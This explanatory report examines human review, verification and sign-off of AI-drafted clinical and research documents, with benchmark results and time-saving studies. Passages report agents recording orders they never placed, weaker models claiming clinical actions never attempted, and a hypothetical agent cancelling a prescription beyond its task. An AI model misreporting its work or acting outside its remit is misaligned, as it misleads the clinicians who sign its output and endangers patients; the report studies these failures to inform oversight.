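# Human oversight and sign-off of multi-step AI agents in research and clinical documentation

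## Clinical and research documents, and what people do before signing them

Human oversight of AI in medical documentation means that people read, check and sign a document after software has drafted it, and answer for it if it turns out to be wrong. The documents are ordinary ones, such as the note of a doctor's appointment, the summary sent to a family doctor after a hospital stay, or the report of a drug trial. Secretaries, trainees and statisticians have long helped doctors and researchers prepare them. Software that drafts the whole text is newer, and some systems now also search a patient's file or the research literature, run calculations and assemble the document before anyone reads it. People in the field often say that such a system keeps a "human in the loop", but the phrase does not specify what the human does.

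### The documents and their readers

A visit note records one appointment. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes a note from a 30-minute checkup in Pennsylvania. Its sections covered the patient's past health, what the doctor found when examining her, and how the doctor assessed and planned to treat her hot flashes and rheumatoid arthritis. The doctor who wrote such a note is often the next person to need it, and can fill some of its gaps from memory.

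Doctors who take over a patient's care after a hospital stay use the discharge summary to learn why the patient came in, what the hospital found and did, and what should happen next. One part, the hospital course summary, describes the stay itself and may have to condense weeks of entries into a page. In Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, hospital physician April Liang estimates that one summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes, depending on the complexity of the case.

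A research paper reports a single study. A systematic review gathers the existing studies on a question using a stated method, so that another team could repeat the search. For example, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, searched five sources, retrieved 1,106 records, assessed 682 in detail and kept 223 studies. A clinical study report is a full account of a trial by its sponsor, the company or institution responsible for running it. It sets out the methods, the statistical analysis and the harms to patients at a length no journal would print, and most readers of the journal article from the same trial never open it.

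| Document | Who writes it | Who signs or approves it | Who relies on it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit note | The clinician who saw the patient | The same clinician | That clinician, colleagues, the patient, billing staff |
| Discharge summary | A doctor on the hospital team, often a trainee | The writer, the senior doctor in charge of the stay, or both | The family doctor, specialists, the next hospital |
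| Systematic review | A team of researchers | All the authors approve the final text | Panels that write treatment guidelines, clinicians |
| Research paper | The researchers who did the study | All the authors approve the final text, and one submits it | Other researchers, clinicians, authors of systematic reviews |
| Clinical study report | The sponsor's medical writers and statisticians | An investigator or a responsible physician at the sponsor | Regulators who decide whether to license the drug |

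Local rules vary, especially on who may sign for whom in a hospital. Journals seldom ask for a signature in ink, and the authors' recorded approval serves the same purpose.

### The software

A language model is a program that responds to requests by generating text, based on patterns in its training text and any material the user supplies, such as a transcript or a set of hospital notes. The output is nearly always fluent, but it can leave out a needed fact (an omission), state a fact wrongly (an inaccuracy), or contain a statement with no basis in the source (a hallucination). In an example of a hallucination from KFF Health News, a note states that the doctor planned to refer the patient to a neurologist, when the doctor may not have said so.

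In clinical work, the source for checking a draft is usually the electronic health record, the hospital's or practice's digital file of a patient's notes, prescriptions and test results. In 2024, 95.0% of US office-based physicians had adopted electronic health records, according to CDC's *NEHRS Results and Publications*. Adoption among non-federal acute care hospitals passed 99% the same year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *ONC*, a trade-press account of a federal data brief.

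Even when physicians have a record, it may lack the facts they need. In NCHS's *2024 National Electronic Health Records Survey public use file national weighted estimates*, 23.3% of physicians said key information was missing to a great extent when they looked for clinical information from outside their own organization, and 62.3% said it was missing to some extent. Nearly half (49.1%) had great difficulty finding what was important among large amounts of low-value information. These answers cover outside records of every kind, so they don't measure the quality of discharge summaries. But they do show that a family doctor reading a discharge summary often has little else to check it against, and that a longer summary would not necessarily help her.

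An ambient scribe is software that drafts a clinical note from a recording of the consultation. With the patient's consent, a phone or other microphone records the conversation. The software converts the speech to text, and a language model then removes the small talk and arranges the rest under the note's headings. The draft goes into the record for the clinician to "review, edit, and sign", according to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, which describes the Cleveland Clinic's introduction of such a tool. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, notes that some products can also write documents such as patient letters, referrals and discharge letters.

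*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* points out that older dictation software also turned speech into notes, but the doctor composed the note aloud. An ambient scribe drafts the note from the doctor's conversation with the patient, so the draft leaves out any finding that nobody says aloud. The Pennsylvania doctor in the KFF Health News article now says what she hears through her stethoscope during the exam so that the scribe will pick it up.

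A scribe works from one conversation, whereas in an agentic workflow a language model carries out a task over several steps, using tools or data sources, and later steps depend on earlier results.

### How many clinicians use AI for documentation

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of the 1,342 US physicians who answered the question in January and February 2026 used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024. The share was 28% for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, and also 28% for summaries of a patient's chart. A physician can be in all three groups, so the shares can't be added together, but at least 30% of respondents used AI for some part of their documentation. The survey's headline figure of 81% is much higher because it covers every kind of AI use and includes the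 9% of physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offers.

All of this is self-reported, but a second survey had a similar result. Doximity, a professional network for clinicians, surveyed 3,151 of its physician members between November 2025 and January 2026, and 29% said they used AI for voice-based documentation, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. Doximity's members may be keener on technology than other doctors. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November that a newer Doximity survey found more than half of physicians using AI every day. That figure includes searching the medical literature, so it is weak evidence about who drafts the notes.

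Counts of hospitals give a higher number. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals using Epic, the country's largest supplier of health record software, had adopted an ambient scribe by June 2025. The study counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had installed a scribe or was installing one, even if many of the hospital's doctors still typed their notes. Doctors with access may also use the tool sparingly. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that only 32% of users turned to their scribe in more than half of their visits.

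Britain was further behind, at least in 2025. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, an online survey of 1,003 general practitioners that August, 14% used an ambient scribe, 39% intended to start soon and 46% had no plans to.

### Four acts and one discharge summary

People usually call what they do with these drafts "checking", a word that covers at least four different acts. Review is reading a draft and judging whether it is acceptable. Verification is checking particular claims against their sources, or repeating the work independently. Sign-off is the recorded act by which a named person adopts a document as correct and their own. Accountability is the duty to answer for the result, and it includes explanation, correction, discipline and compensation. A doctor working alone may do the first three within a couple of minutes, which is probably why people use the words interchangeably. An invented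 case shows how the four differ.

Mrs. Dunn, 74, has an irregular heartbeat and takes warfarin, a blood thinner, to prevent a stroke. She comes into hospital with pneumonia, and the antibiotics make the effect of warfarin hard to control. On the fourth day the team stops the warfarin and, once her blood tests allow, starts apixaban, a blood thinner that needs no routine clotting tests. An AI system drafts her discharge summary using the medication list from her admission notes, so the draft has her going home on warfarin. The follow-up plan is for her family doctor to repeat the clotting test in a week and adjust the dose.

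Dr. Marsh reads the draft, which is clear and well ordered. Many patients with Mrs. Dunn's condition take warfarin, and a careful doctor would request a clotting test soon after discharge, so he judges the summary acceptable. His review isn't a bad one, since nothing in the draft looks wrong, but he could see the error only by checking the draft against her record.

Dr. Okoro does open the record. She compares the blood thinner in the draft with the prescription chart and the note from day four, finds that the drug was switched, and changes "warfarin" to "apixaban". She has verified only the claim she set out to check. The follow-up plan a few lines down still asks for a clotting test and a dose adjustment, which make sense only for warfarin.

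Dr. Weiss, the senior doctor in charge of the hospital stay, signs the document. The record will show her name and the time whether she read every line or none. The legal meaning of her signature depends on local rules.

The family doctor receives a summary that lists apixaban but doesn't mention that the hospital stopped warfarin. He adds apixaban to Mrs. Dunn's prescriptions and leaves warfarin in place, because he takes the request for a clotting test to mean that warfarin continues. Mrs. Dunn takes both, bleeds, and goes back to hospital. Her daughter complains, and the hospital must explain what went wrong and correct the summary. It may also have to pay. The hospital is accountable even though its managers never saw the draft, and Dr. Weiss or the company that sold the software may also be held accountable. In the American Medical Association's survey, clear liability frameworks for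 errors were among doctors' top regulatory priorities.

A similar real case occurred at Stanford in 2025, when hospital physicians tried out a tool that drafted discharge summaries. One draft recorded that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but didn't mention that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment and that the tablets were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. Someone reading only the summary would naturally assume the tablets were the rest of the treatment. One physician rated the draft as likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers later concluded that it posed no risk. People can therefore disagree about whether an omission matters even after they have found it.

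Research teams divide the same acts among themselves, often more deliberately than hospitals do. When Xu and colleagues screened titles and abstracts, two authors worked independently, which allowed verification by repetition. On a subset that both had judged, they agreed 85% of the time before discussing their differences. One author then labeled each included study by topic and method, and a second looked over the labels. The team calls this part of a "structured verification". Under the definitions here, it is verification only if the second author went back to the study, and review if the second author just read the labels and found them sensible. Seven of the paper's thirteen authors did the labeling. The other six put their names to labels they had not assigned, which is normal in research and shows that sign-off can extend beyond what the signer has personally checked.

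The multi-step system in Mrs. Dunn's case made its mistake early, when it took the medication list from the admission notes instead of the current prescriptions. A person who had to approve that choice before the system continued might have caught the mistake in seconds. By the time Dr. Marsh saw the draft, the mistake was part of a plausible sentence, and the follow-up plan was based on it. Another program could attempt Dr. Okoro's comparison, so a person may no longer need to do it. Signing a document and answering for it are harder to hand over, because a program cannot face discipline or pay compensation.

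Policy debate has mostly gone no further than demanding human review. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), a guide from a US health policy research organization, asks who reviews AI work and what mechanisms exist to override it. Clinical and research documents require a more exact question. When a system has done the searching, analysis and writing, which of the four acts does the document still require, from whom, and at what point in the work?

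## How a multi-step agent differs from a model that drafts text

If Mrs. Dunn's hospital had pasted her notes into a language model and asked for a discharge summary, Dr. Marsh could have checked the summary against those notes. A multi-step agent makes choices before it drafts anything, such as which parts of the record to open and which of two conflicting medication lists to use, and the finished draft may not show any of them.

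### The parts of an agentic workflow

Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, explain agents by starting with simpler uses of the same kind of model. In the simplest, a user sends one prompt and the model returns one text. A chatbot repeats this exchange, including the earlier messages in the model's input each time. Developers can then let the model make tool calls, which are requests to another program to run a search, do a calculation or add an entry to a record, for example. An agent makes these calls in a loop. A surrounding program tracks progress and prompts the model for the next step. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the model's input and prompts it again, until the task is finished or needs a person's judgment.

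The loop needs a goal, a plan, a memory of the state of the task, a choice of tools and a way of reacting to intermediate results. In Mrs. Dunn's case, the goal is a discharge summary. The plan splits it into smaller jobs, such as finding out why she came in and listing her current medicines. The state is whatever the system has found so far, including the warfarin on her admission list. For the medicines, the model can choose between a tool that opens the admission notes and one that opens the prescription chart. A system that opened both and reacted to intermediate results would find two different blood thinners, search the daily notes for an explanation and discover the switch on day four. The system that drafted her summary used only the admission list. Its plan may not have included the chart, or the tool for opening the chart may have failed, and Dr. Marsh couldn't have told which from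 the draft.

*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* describes an agent meant to evaluate a patient for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The agent must decide which tests to order, in what sequence, and how to interpret them. A more advanced agent also plans different next steps for different results. The main risk the article identifies is that such a plan could go beyond the agent's agreed scope without a clinician's approval.

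Developers decide how much freedom the model has inside the loop. Ngo and colleagues describe one design, ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting and chooses each step as it goes. ReAct handles ambiguous material well but can behave unpredictably. In StateFlow, developers define the stages and the permitted moves between them in advance, which makes the system more consistent and easier to follow. Many real systems combine the two designs.

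### MedAgentBrief, step by step

MedAgentBrief, a Stanford system that summarizes hospital stays, leaves the model very little freedom. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, set out its steps, which are the same for every patient:

1. A language model writes a first draft from only two documents, the admission note and the last progress note.
2. The model works through the remaining progress notes in date order. At each one, a prompt tells it to pick out the important information, fit it into the summary and tag every new statement with the note it came from.
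3. The model goes over the whole summary, looking for claims that the notes don't support, and tries to correct them.
4. The system turns the tags into citations that lead to the full source notes.

The tags are an example of provenance links, which point from a statement to the passage or data behind it. For Mrs. Dunn, the first draft would probably have started from the warfarin in her admission note, and the model could then have corrected it using the note from day four. But MedAgentBrief reads notes and not the prescription chart, so if the team had changed the drug on the chart without writing a note about it, the system could not have detected the change.

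In a 2025 preprint, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues compared this sequence with a single prompt containing all of a patient's notes. They used the records of 30 patients who spent 2 to 14 days in Stanford's hospital in 2023 and 2024. The median patient had 12 progress notes, so the second step typically took about 11 rounds. For each patient, senior doctors picked three facts that a good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up, for a total of 90. With GPT-4o, the share of these facts present in the summaries rose from 48% with the single prompt to 65% with MedAgentBrief, as scored by a jury of language models. Every other model tested also did better with the longer process. It took longer and cost more per patient, as expected with about a dozen requests instead of one.

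A gain of 17 points from the same model is large, but the better summaries still left out about a third of the facts that senior doctors considered essential. The summaries also contradicted between 10% and 25% of key facts, depending on the system. In one case, a patient had switched to apixaban from fondaparinux, another blood thinner, but the summary said only that the patient had started apixaban. Mrs. Dunn's family doctor received much the same misleading account.

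These are also older models. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and a current model might do well enough with a single prompt to narrow the gap. The comparison changed several things at once, including the reading order and the final check, so it can't show which of them helped. Checking a list of three facts per patient also doesn't catch an invented statement about something else. The result is decent evidence that splitting up the work can reduce omissions, but weak evidence about how many omissions a hospital would see today.

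### Whether a fixed sequence counts as an agent

Despite its name, MedAgentBrief, which Grolleau and colleagues describe as a "multi-step workflow", is not an agent under the definition in a recent review by Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. They require a system to plan toward a goal, keep some context or memory, select its tools or actions, evaluate the results and adapt. They explicitly say that having several steps, using external tools or combining several agents is not enough. MedAgentBrief has a goal, and its growing summary serves as a memory, but its developers chose the order of the steps, and a surprising progress note never changes what it looks at next.

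Other authors define agents differently. Ardic (2026) agrees about planning, tools and adaptation but doesn't consider memory essential. In *An Expanding Role for Agentic AI in Healthcare*, Halamka and Cerrato of the Mayo Clinic Platform distinguish agents by their acting on a language model's output. Ngo and colleagues' definition is looser than Baydili's because it allows predefined instructions, but it includes human oversight. Ardic treats oversight as a safeguard that people add to an agent. His usage seems better, since a definition that includes oversight leaves out unsupervised agents, which are probably the most worrying.

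There is a good case for the strict definition, which counts a system as agentic only if it chooses its own path. A fixed pipeline goes through the same stages every time, so a hospital can test each stage before anyone uses it. An agent that chooses its own path may do something on its thousandth patient that it never did in testing. If vendors can call both agentic, a buyer can't tell from the word which kind of system they are getting.

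For oversight, though, it is more useful to include any multi-step task in which later steps depend on earlier results. MedAgentBrief fits that description. An error in its first draft can survive every round of refinement, and the doctor at the end receives a finished text whether or not the system chose its own steps. That difference still affects how to check the work. A checker who knows MedAgentBrief's design knows that it went through every progress note. With an agent that picks its own steps, the checker needs the trace, the record of the steps, tool calls and intermediate results.

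### From a draft to an action

Systems also differ in what their output can do before a person intervenes. In a later hospital pilot of MedAgentBrief, doctors received the summary by email, so it changed nothing in the record until a doctor copied something from it.

Epic's AI Charting listens to the visit, drafts the note and also "queues up orders based on the conversation", according to Epic's announcement. Epic released it on February 4, 2026, and seven healthcare organizations had adopted it at launch, according to TechTarget's *Navigating the regulatory pitfalls of AI charting*. The clinician now has to check both the note and the proposed orders, which need different kinds of attention. The note is right if it matches what happened in the visit, but an order can match the conversation and still be wrong for the patient, for example if the patient has kidney problems that nobody mentioned.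 One of Epic's vice presidents told Healthcare Dive that the company wants to go beyond documentation and make the tool "an active assistant in the room".

The most autonomous agents enter orders in the record themselves, or clean a research dataset, run the analysis and write up the result. Baydili and colleagues stress that drafting orders for approval and placing an order are different levels of agency. Ngo and colleagues argue that the potential harm generally grows with the permissions of the agent's tools. They also see this as an advantage, because permissions are ordinary software controls. A hospital can give a tool read-only access, limit it to one patient, or make it hold every entry for approval, and those limits apply whatever text the model produces.

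Drafts can still cause harm. Mrs. Dunn bled because of a document, and *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) points out that agents connected to the record may influence decisions even when they place no orders. But at least three things change once a system can act.

Some of an agent's actions are irreversible. A doctor can fix a draft before anyone relies on it, but correcting the record can't undo a dose the patient has already taken. Research mistakes are often easier to reverse, since a team that has kept its raw data can usually rerun a bad analysis. But if an agent shows researchers in a blinded trial who received which treatment, the blinding can't be restored. Baydili and colleagues therefore want people to intervene before irreversible or high-consequence actions.

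Errors in the middle of the work are also harder to see. Baydili and colleagues warn that a correct-looking result can hide an unsafe sequence of actions, and that a mistake about the patient's identity can carry through every later step. In research, such errors may be even harder to notice. Suppose an agent compares readmissions under two drugs and, while cleaning the data, drops every patient without a follow-up visit, including some who had died. It then does the statistics correctly and writes a paragraph that matches its table, so a co-author who compares the two will find nothing wrong.

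An agent can also act outside its task. Suppose the system drafting Mrs. Dunn's summary finds warfarin and apixaban both active on her chart and cancels one of them. Even if it cancels the right one, Dr. Marsh may not notice, because he asked for a summary and has no reason to look for a canceled prescription. A model that only returns text can suggest canceling a drug, but the suggestion is on the page in front of him.

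### How small errors compound

A system that gets each step right 98% of the time sounds reliable. If it needs 20 steps, and a fault in one has no bearing on the others, the chance of a run without any fault is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If an agent takes 20 steps and each has an independent 2% chance of a fault, about one run in three contains at least one fault. A check after every step that finds and repairs half of the faults lowers the rate per step to 1%, but nearly one run in five still contains a fault (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). For 95% of runs to be free of faults, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

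The calculation is useful as a warning, but real faults aren't independent. For one thing, they cause each other, as the wrong medication list did with Mrs. Dunn's follow-up plan. When faults bunch together like this, a given average success rate goes with more clean runs than the formula predicts, and the runs that do fail contain more errors. (If 98% is the success rate of a step when everything before it was right, then the 67% is exact, and independence doesn't matter.)

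Faults also cluster in particular kinds of step, which has the opposite effect and lowers the share of faultless runs. If 19 steps never fail and one fails 40% of the time, the average success rate per step is still 98%, but only 60% of runs are faultless. There is some evidence that agents fail in this uneven way. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026) tested six leading models on a set of tasks, 30 of which required recording a blood pressure. Three models passed all 30, two passed none and one passed 13%. A model that misunderstands the required format will misunderstand it every time, and an average over many kinds of task can hide this.

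The optimistic 82% also depends on the checks being independent. If the same model checks its own work, it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the fault. Baydili and colleagues make a similar point about systems with several agents, which can duplicate errors as well as catch them. In Mrs. Dunn's case, a program that compared the follow-up plan with the draft's medication list would have found them consistent, and would have had to check the prescription chart to find the error.

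### How well agents handle health records

The best-known test of agents in health records is MedAgentBench, also from Stanford. It has 300 physician-written tasks, such as looking up a result or placing an order, on a test server with the de-identified records of 100 patients (*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, 2026). An agent has up to eight rounds per task. In early results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scored highest at 69.67%, and GPT-4o scored 64%, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. In *Cura 1T* (July 2026), Chen, Qi and colleagues reported 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 94.0% for their own company's model.

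So scores are close to the benchmark's maximum, but the benchmark is fairly undemanding. Most of the tasks are single operations, and only three of the original 300 require a medication order. The original server confirms an order without saving it, so an agent gets no signal when a real record system would have refused the order. Some of the improvement may also have little to do with medicine. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* traced systematic failures on two types of task to the benchmark's undocumented formatting rule for recording the route by which a patient receives a drug. Chen and colleagues, who ran the tasks against a working server, found that their starting model often identified the right action but submitted it with a missing field or a wrong code.

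A harder successor gives a very different picture. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, built 100 tasks from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. An agent has to search the record, reason about what it finds, place the orders and write the note, which takes an average of 27 tool calls. The server carries out the orders, and the graders check that they exist afterwards. Each model attempted every task three times. Three models appear in both sets of results:

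| Model | MedAgentBench | PhysicianBench, average of single runs | PhysicianBench, success in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 46.3% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 6.0% | 3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | 17.0% | 5% |

GPT-5.5 had the best score on PhysicianBench, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.7%. Different teams ran the two benchmarks with different software around the models, which may explain part of the gap. The newest models in the PhysicianBench results date from April 2026, and later ones may well do better.

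The scoring is also strict. According to Liu and colleagues' project website, an agent must pass every checkpoint to pass a task, and tasks average nearly seven checkpoints. If checkpoints were independent, an agent that passed 89% of them would complete only about 46% of tasks. A failed task is therefore not necessarily dangerous. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often, they reached roughly the right answer but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. A clinician may find nothing to object to in such a note, because the problem is what it leaves out.

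The results over three runs again show faults clustering in certain tasks. If GPT-5.5 had a 46.3% chance on every task and every run were independent, it would have succeeded all three times on about 10% of tasks. It did so on 28%, which means that it could do some tasks reliably but mostly failed at others. A hospital could use this to decide which tasks to give an agent, but it would need its own tests, since PhysicianBench doesn't yet cover discharge summaries.

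When the agents failed to carry out an action, the usual reason was that they had written it in the note but never placed the order. This matters especially for anyone who signs the note, because a doctor might agree with a referral to a cardiologist that was never ordered. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents that talk to patients, found that weak models claimed clinical actions they had never attempted, but this was largely absent in the stronger Claude and GPT models. *PhysicianBench* suggests that strong models still write notes that don't match the record when the work is long enough.

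An agent may act differently when given the same patient again. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs, using two small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. With the larger model, at a setting that allows more random variation, the agent placed an order in at least one run on 43 tasks, and on all 43 the orders differed between runs. On 26 of them it sometimes placed no order, and on 28 it changed a code, a value or a dose. At a setting with almost no randomness, the orders still differed on 11 of 21 tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that these rates apply to other models, and leading models may be much more consistent. The benchmark often gave quite different orders the same failing mark, so a single score can't show how consistent an agent is.

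The gap between what an agent can do and what it does reliably also appears outside medicine. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of 16 hours or more at a 50% success rate, but about 3 hours at 80%. These are software tasks, so neither number carries over to a hospital. A discharge summary takes April Liang 15 to 30 minutes, well inside both horizons, but programmers can often run a test to see whether code works, and there is no such test for a discharge summary.

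## Time saved: what has been measured once checking is counted

With no quick test for a discharge summary, a doctor who wants to know whether it is right has to open the record and look. The minutes she spends there count against whatever time the draft saved her. It is often unclear whether a claim about AI documentation includes those minutes, because people use "time saved" for at least five things:

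- Drafting time is how long it takes to get a first version. MedAgentBrief drafts overnight, so for the doctor it is close to zero.
- Net time saved is the time to write a document unaided, minus the time to read, verify and correct the AI draft.
- Perceived time is what users estimate when a survey asks how much they saved.
- Mental effort is how hard or tiring the work feels. It can fall even if the work takes as long as before.
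- Extra output is the additional work people get through, such as more visits in a week.

### Net time saved, with numbers

As a formula:

Net time saved = time to write unaided − (time to read + time to verify + time to correct)

Suppose that Mrs. Dunn's summary would take 11 minutes to write unaided, and that reading the AI draft takes 2 minutes and correcting it another 2. (These numbers are invented.) The result then depends on verification:

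- No verification: 11 − (2 + 0 + 2) = 7 minutes saved
- 3 minutes of verification: 11 − (2 + 3 + 2) = 4 minutes saved
- 7 minutes of verification: 11 − (2 + 7 + 2) = 0 minutes saved

Dr. Marsh, who only reads the draft and tidies the wording, saves 7 minutes but leaves in the warfarin, a blood thinner. Dr. Okoro spends 3 minutes verifying only the blood thinner and saves 4. A doctor who traces every medicine, result and appointment back to the record might need 7 minutes, which would cancel the saving. The doctor who checks least saves the most time, so a manager looking at a time log couldn't tell whether the saving came from the software or from skipped checks.

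The formula is slightly biased against the software. A doctor writing from scratch has to consult the chart to know what to write, so her 11 minutes already include some checking. Her summary may also contain errors. A fair comparison would measure how long each method takes to reach the same accuracy. The studies below measure either time alone or time with a separate rating of accuracy or quality.

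### Two randomized trials of scribes

Ambient scribes should make it easier to save time even after checking is counted, because the doctor was in the room and can check much of the draft from memory. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA to Microsoft's DAX Copilot scribe, the Nabla scribe, or their usual way of working. The two-month trial began in November 2024. Its main outcome was the time each physician spent in notes, as logged by the electronic record. That should include time spent reading and editing a draft, but not time spent looking elsewhere in the record to check it.

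Compared with the control group, time in notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX, which was not significant. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users' time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. Physicians in the control group, who had no scribe, also got faster by 18 seconds. The difference between the groups was therefore 23 seconds, and without a control group the full 41 seconds would have been attributed to Nabla.

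Physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of visits, so the average includes many notes they wrote without it. If the whole gain came from the visits with Nabla, it would be about 78 seconds for each of those notes. This estimate assumes that physicians chose those visits at random, but they may well have picked the ones that suited the software.

Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* describes a longer, smaller Wisconsin trial, in which 66 practitioners in two states took part over 24 weeks. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, at a randomly assigned time. Practitioners spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (0.36 hours), with a confidence interval from roughly 10 to 33 minutes. They used the scribe for 38% of notes.

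Work outside normal hours fell by half an hour a day, but the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the top 3% of daily observations, so a few very long evenings influenced it heavily. Time was also a secondary outcome, after exhaustion and professional fulfillment. The result for exhaustion was clearer, with a drop of 0.44 points on a five-point scale that also covers feeling disengaged from other people.

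### Sixteen minutes or half an hour

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) is the largest study, and it is observational. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom had access to a scribe. It compared the change in adopters' time with the change among clinicians without scribes, which removes trends that affected both groups alike. The results are per eight hours of scheduled appointments, about a full day of clinic.

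| Group | Clinicians | Documentation time | Total time in the record | Visits per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 1,809 | 16.0 minutes less | 13.4 minutes less | 0.49 more |
| Scribe in at least half of visits | 577 | 27.3 minutes less | 21.3 minutes less | 1.02 more |
| Lower or unknown use | 1,232 | 9.8 minutes less | 9.1 minutes less | 0.20 more (not significant) |

A press report of "modest" savings and one of nearly half an hour a day for heavy users can both be accurate. The average for the two smaller groups, weighted by their size, is 15.4 minutes, close to the 16.0 the paper reports for everyone.

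Clinicians at four of the five systems had opted in, and the heavy users then chose to use the scribe often. The heavy users also had more time to save, because they started with 2.85 hours of documentation per eight scheduled hours, compared with 2.61 for the other adopters. A reluctant user therefore might not save 27 minutes by switching the scribe on more often.

Some evidence suggests that using AI scribes more often saves more time. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI scribes save more time for high-documenting physicians* describes a study at the University of California, San Francisco, in which documentation time fell by just over 30 seconds per scheduled hour for every 10% of encounters with a scribe. A physician who used a scribe in half of all visits would save about 20 minutes over eight scheduled hours. Physicians who had been slow at documentation saved more than quick ones, though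 this may be partly because people measured at an unusually slow time tend to speed up anyway.

In the JAMA study, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation but only 13.4 fewer in the record as a whole. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians moved some of the saved time to other tasks, such as answering messages or reviewing documentation for accuracy. They didn't measure how clinicians used that time, and the gap is small enough to be chance. But if a doctor checks a note by opening old results, that time counts as record use and may not count as documentation. Total record time, which fell by about 3%, is therefore a closer measure of net time saved than documentation time, which fell by about 10%.

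Both figures are small compared with the total work. NEJM Clinician reports a saving of about 2 minutes of record time per hour of clinical care. Primary care clinicians were spending about an hour in the record for each hour of care. Time in the record outside working hours did not fall significantly.

The unit for time saved is easy to get wrong. Shroff (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes*, gives the saving as 16 minutes per visit. But adopters had been spending about 161 minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, so at that rate ten visits would have eliminated nearly all of it. TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience* mentions claims of about an hour a day, more than twice the measured saving for even heavy users.

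In a University of Chicago study led by Kevin Pearlman, scribe users spent 8.5% less time in the record than matched colleagues, a larger effect than the JAMA paper found. In UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection*, Pearlman says a clinician who sees 20 patients a day and saves 2 or 3 minutes on each could recover several hours a week. His arithmetic is right, but saving even 2 minutes per patient would come to 40 minutes a day, about three times the five-system average.

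### Where the saved minutes go

Software logs miss work that a doctor does while the software is idle. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026) used trained observers to time 169 consultations at a hospital in Singapore, where nine clinicians worked with and without an AI scribe. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation with the scribe. But the total time per patient, including preparation and any documentation afterwards, did not differ significantly (13.7 minutes without the scribe and 13.2 with it).

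The study had few clinicians and its consultations varied widely in length, so it could easily have missed a real saving of half a minute. It does show how a 15% gain in one part of the job can shrink to about 4% over the whole job. The share of the consultation that clinicians spent looking at the patient also rose, from 70% to 77%. If the effort they saved went into this, patients may have benefited even though the clinic ran no faster.

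Time saved in writing notes may be partly offset by the extra time other people spend reading them. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, reports a study in which clinicians spent modestly less time documenting while their notes got longer. Everyone who later treats the patient needs more time to read a longer note, and logs of the writer's time don't include that extra reading.

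Savings also depend on what the AI scribe replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of scribes in emergency departments, includes a study of one department that already had human scribes. Physicians there spent 4.3 minutes in each adult patient's notes with the AI and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. They had little writing time to save, because the human scribes were already doing the writing. In another department, where the AI was compared with standard documentation, its use was associated with 28% less documentation time on shift. However, physicians there used it in only 11% of eligible encounters, mostly for less serious cases, so the notes may have been quicker to write anyway.

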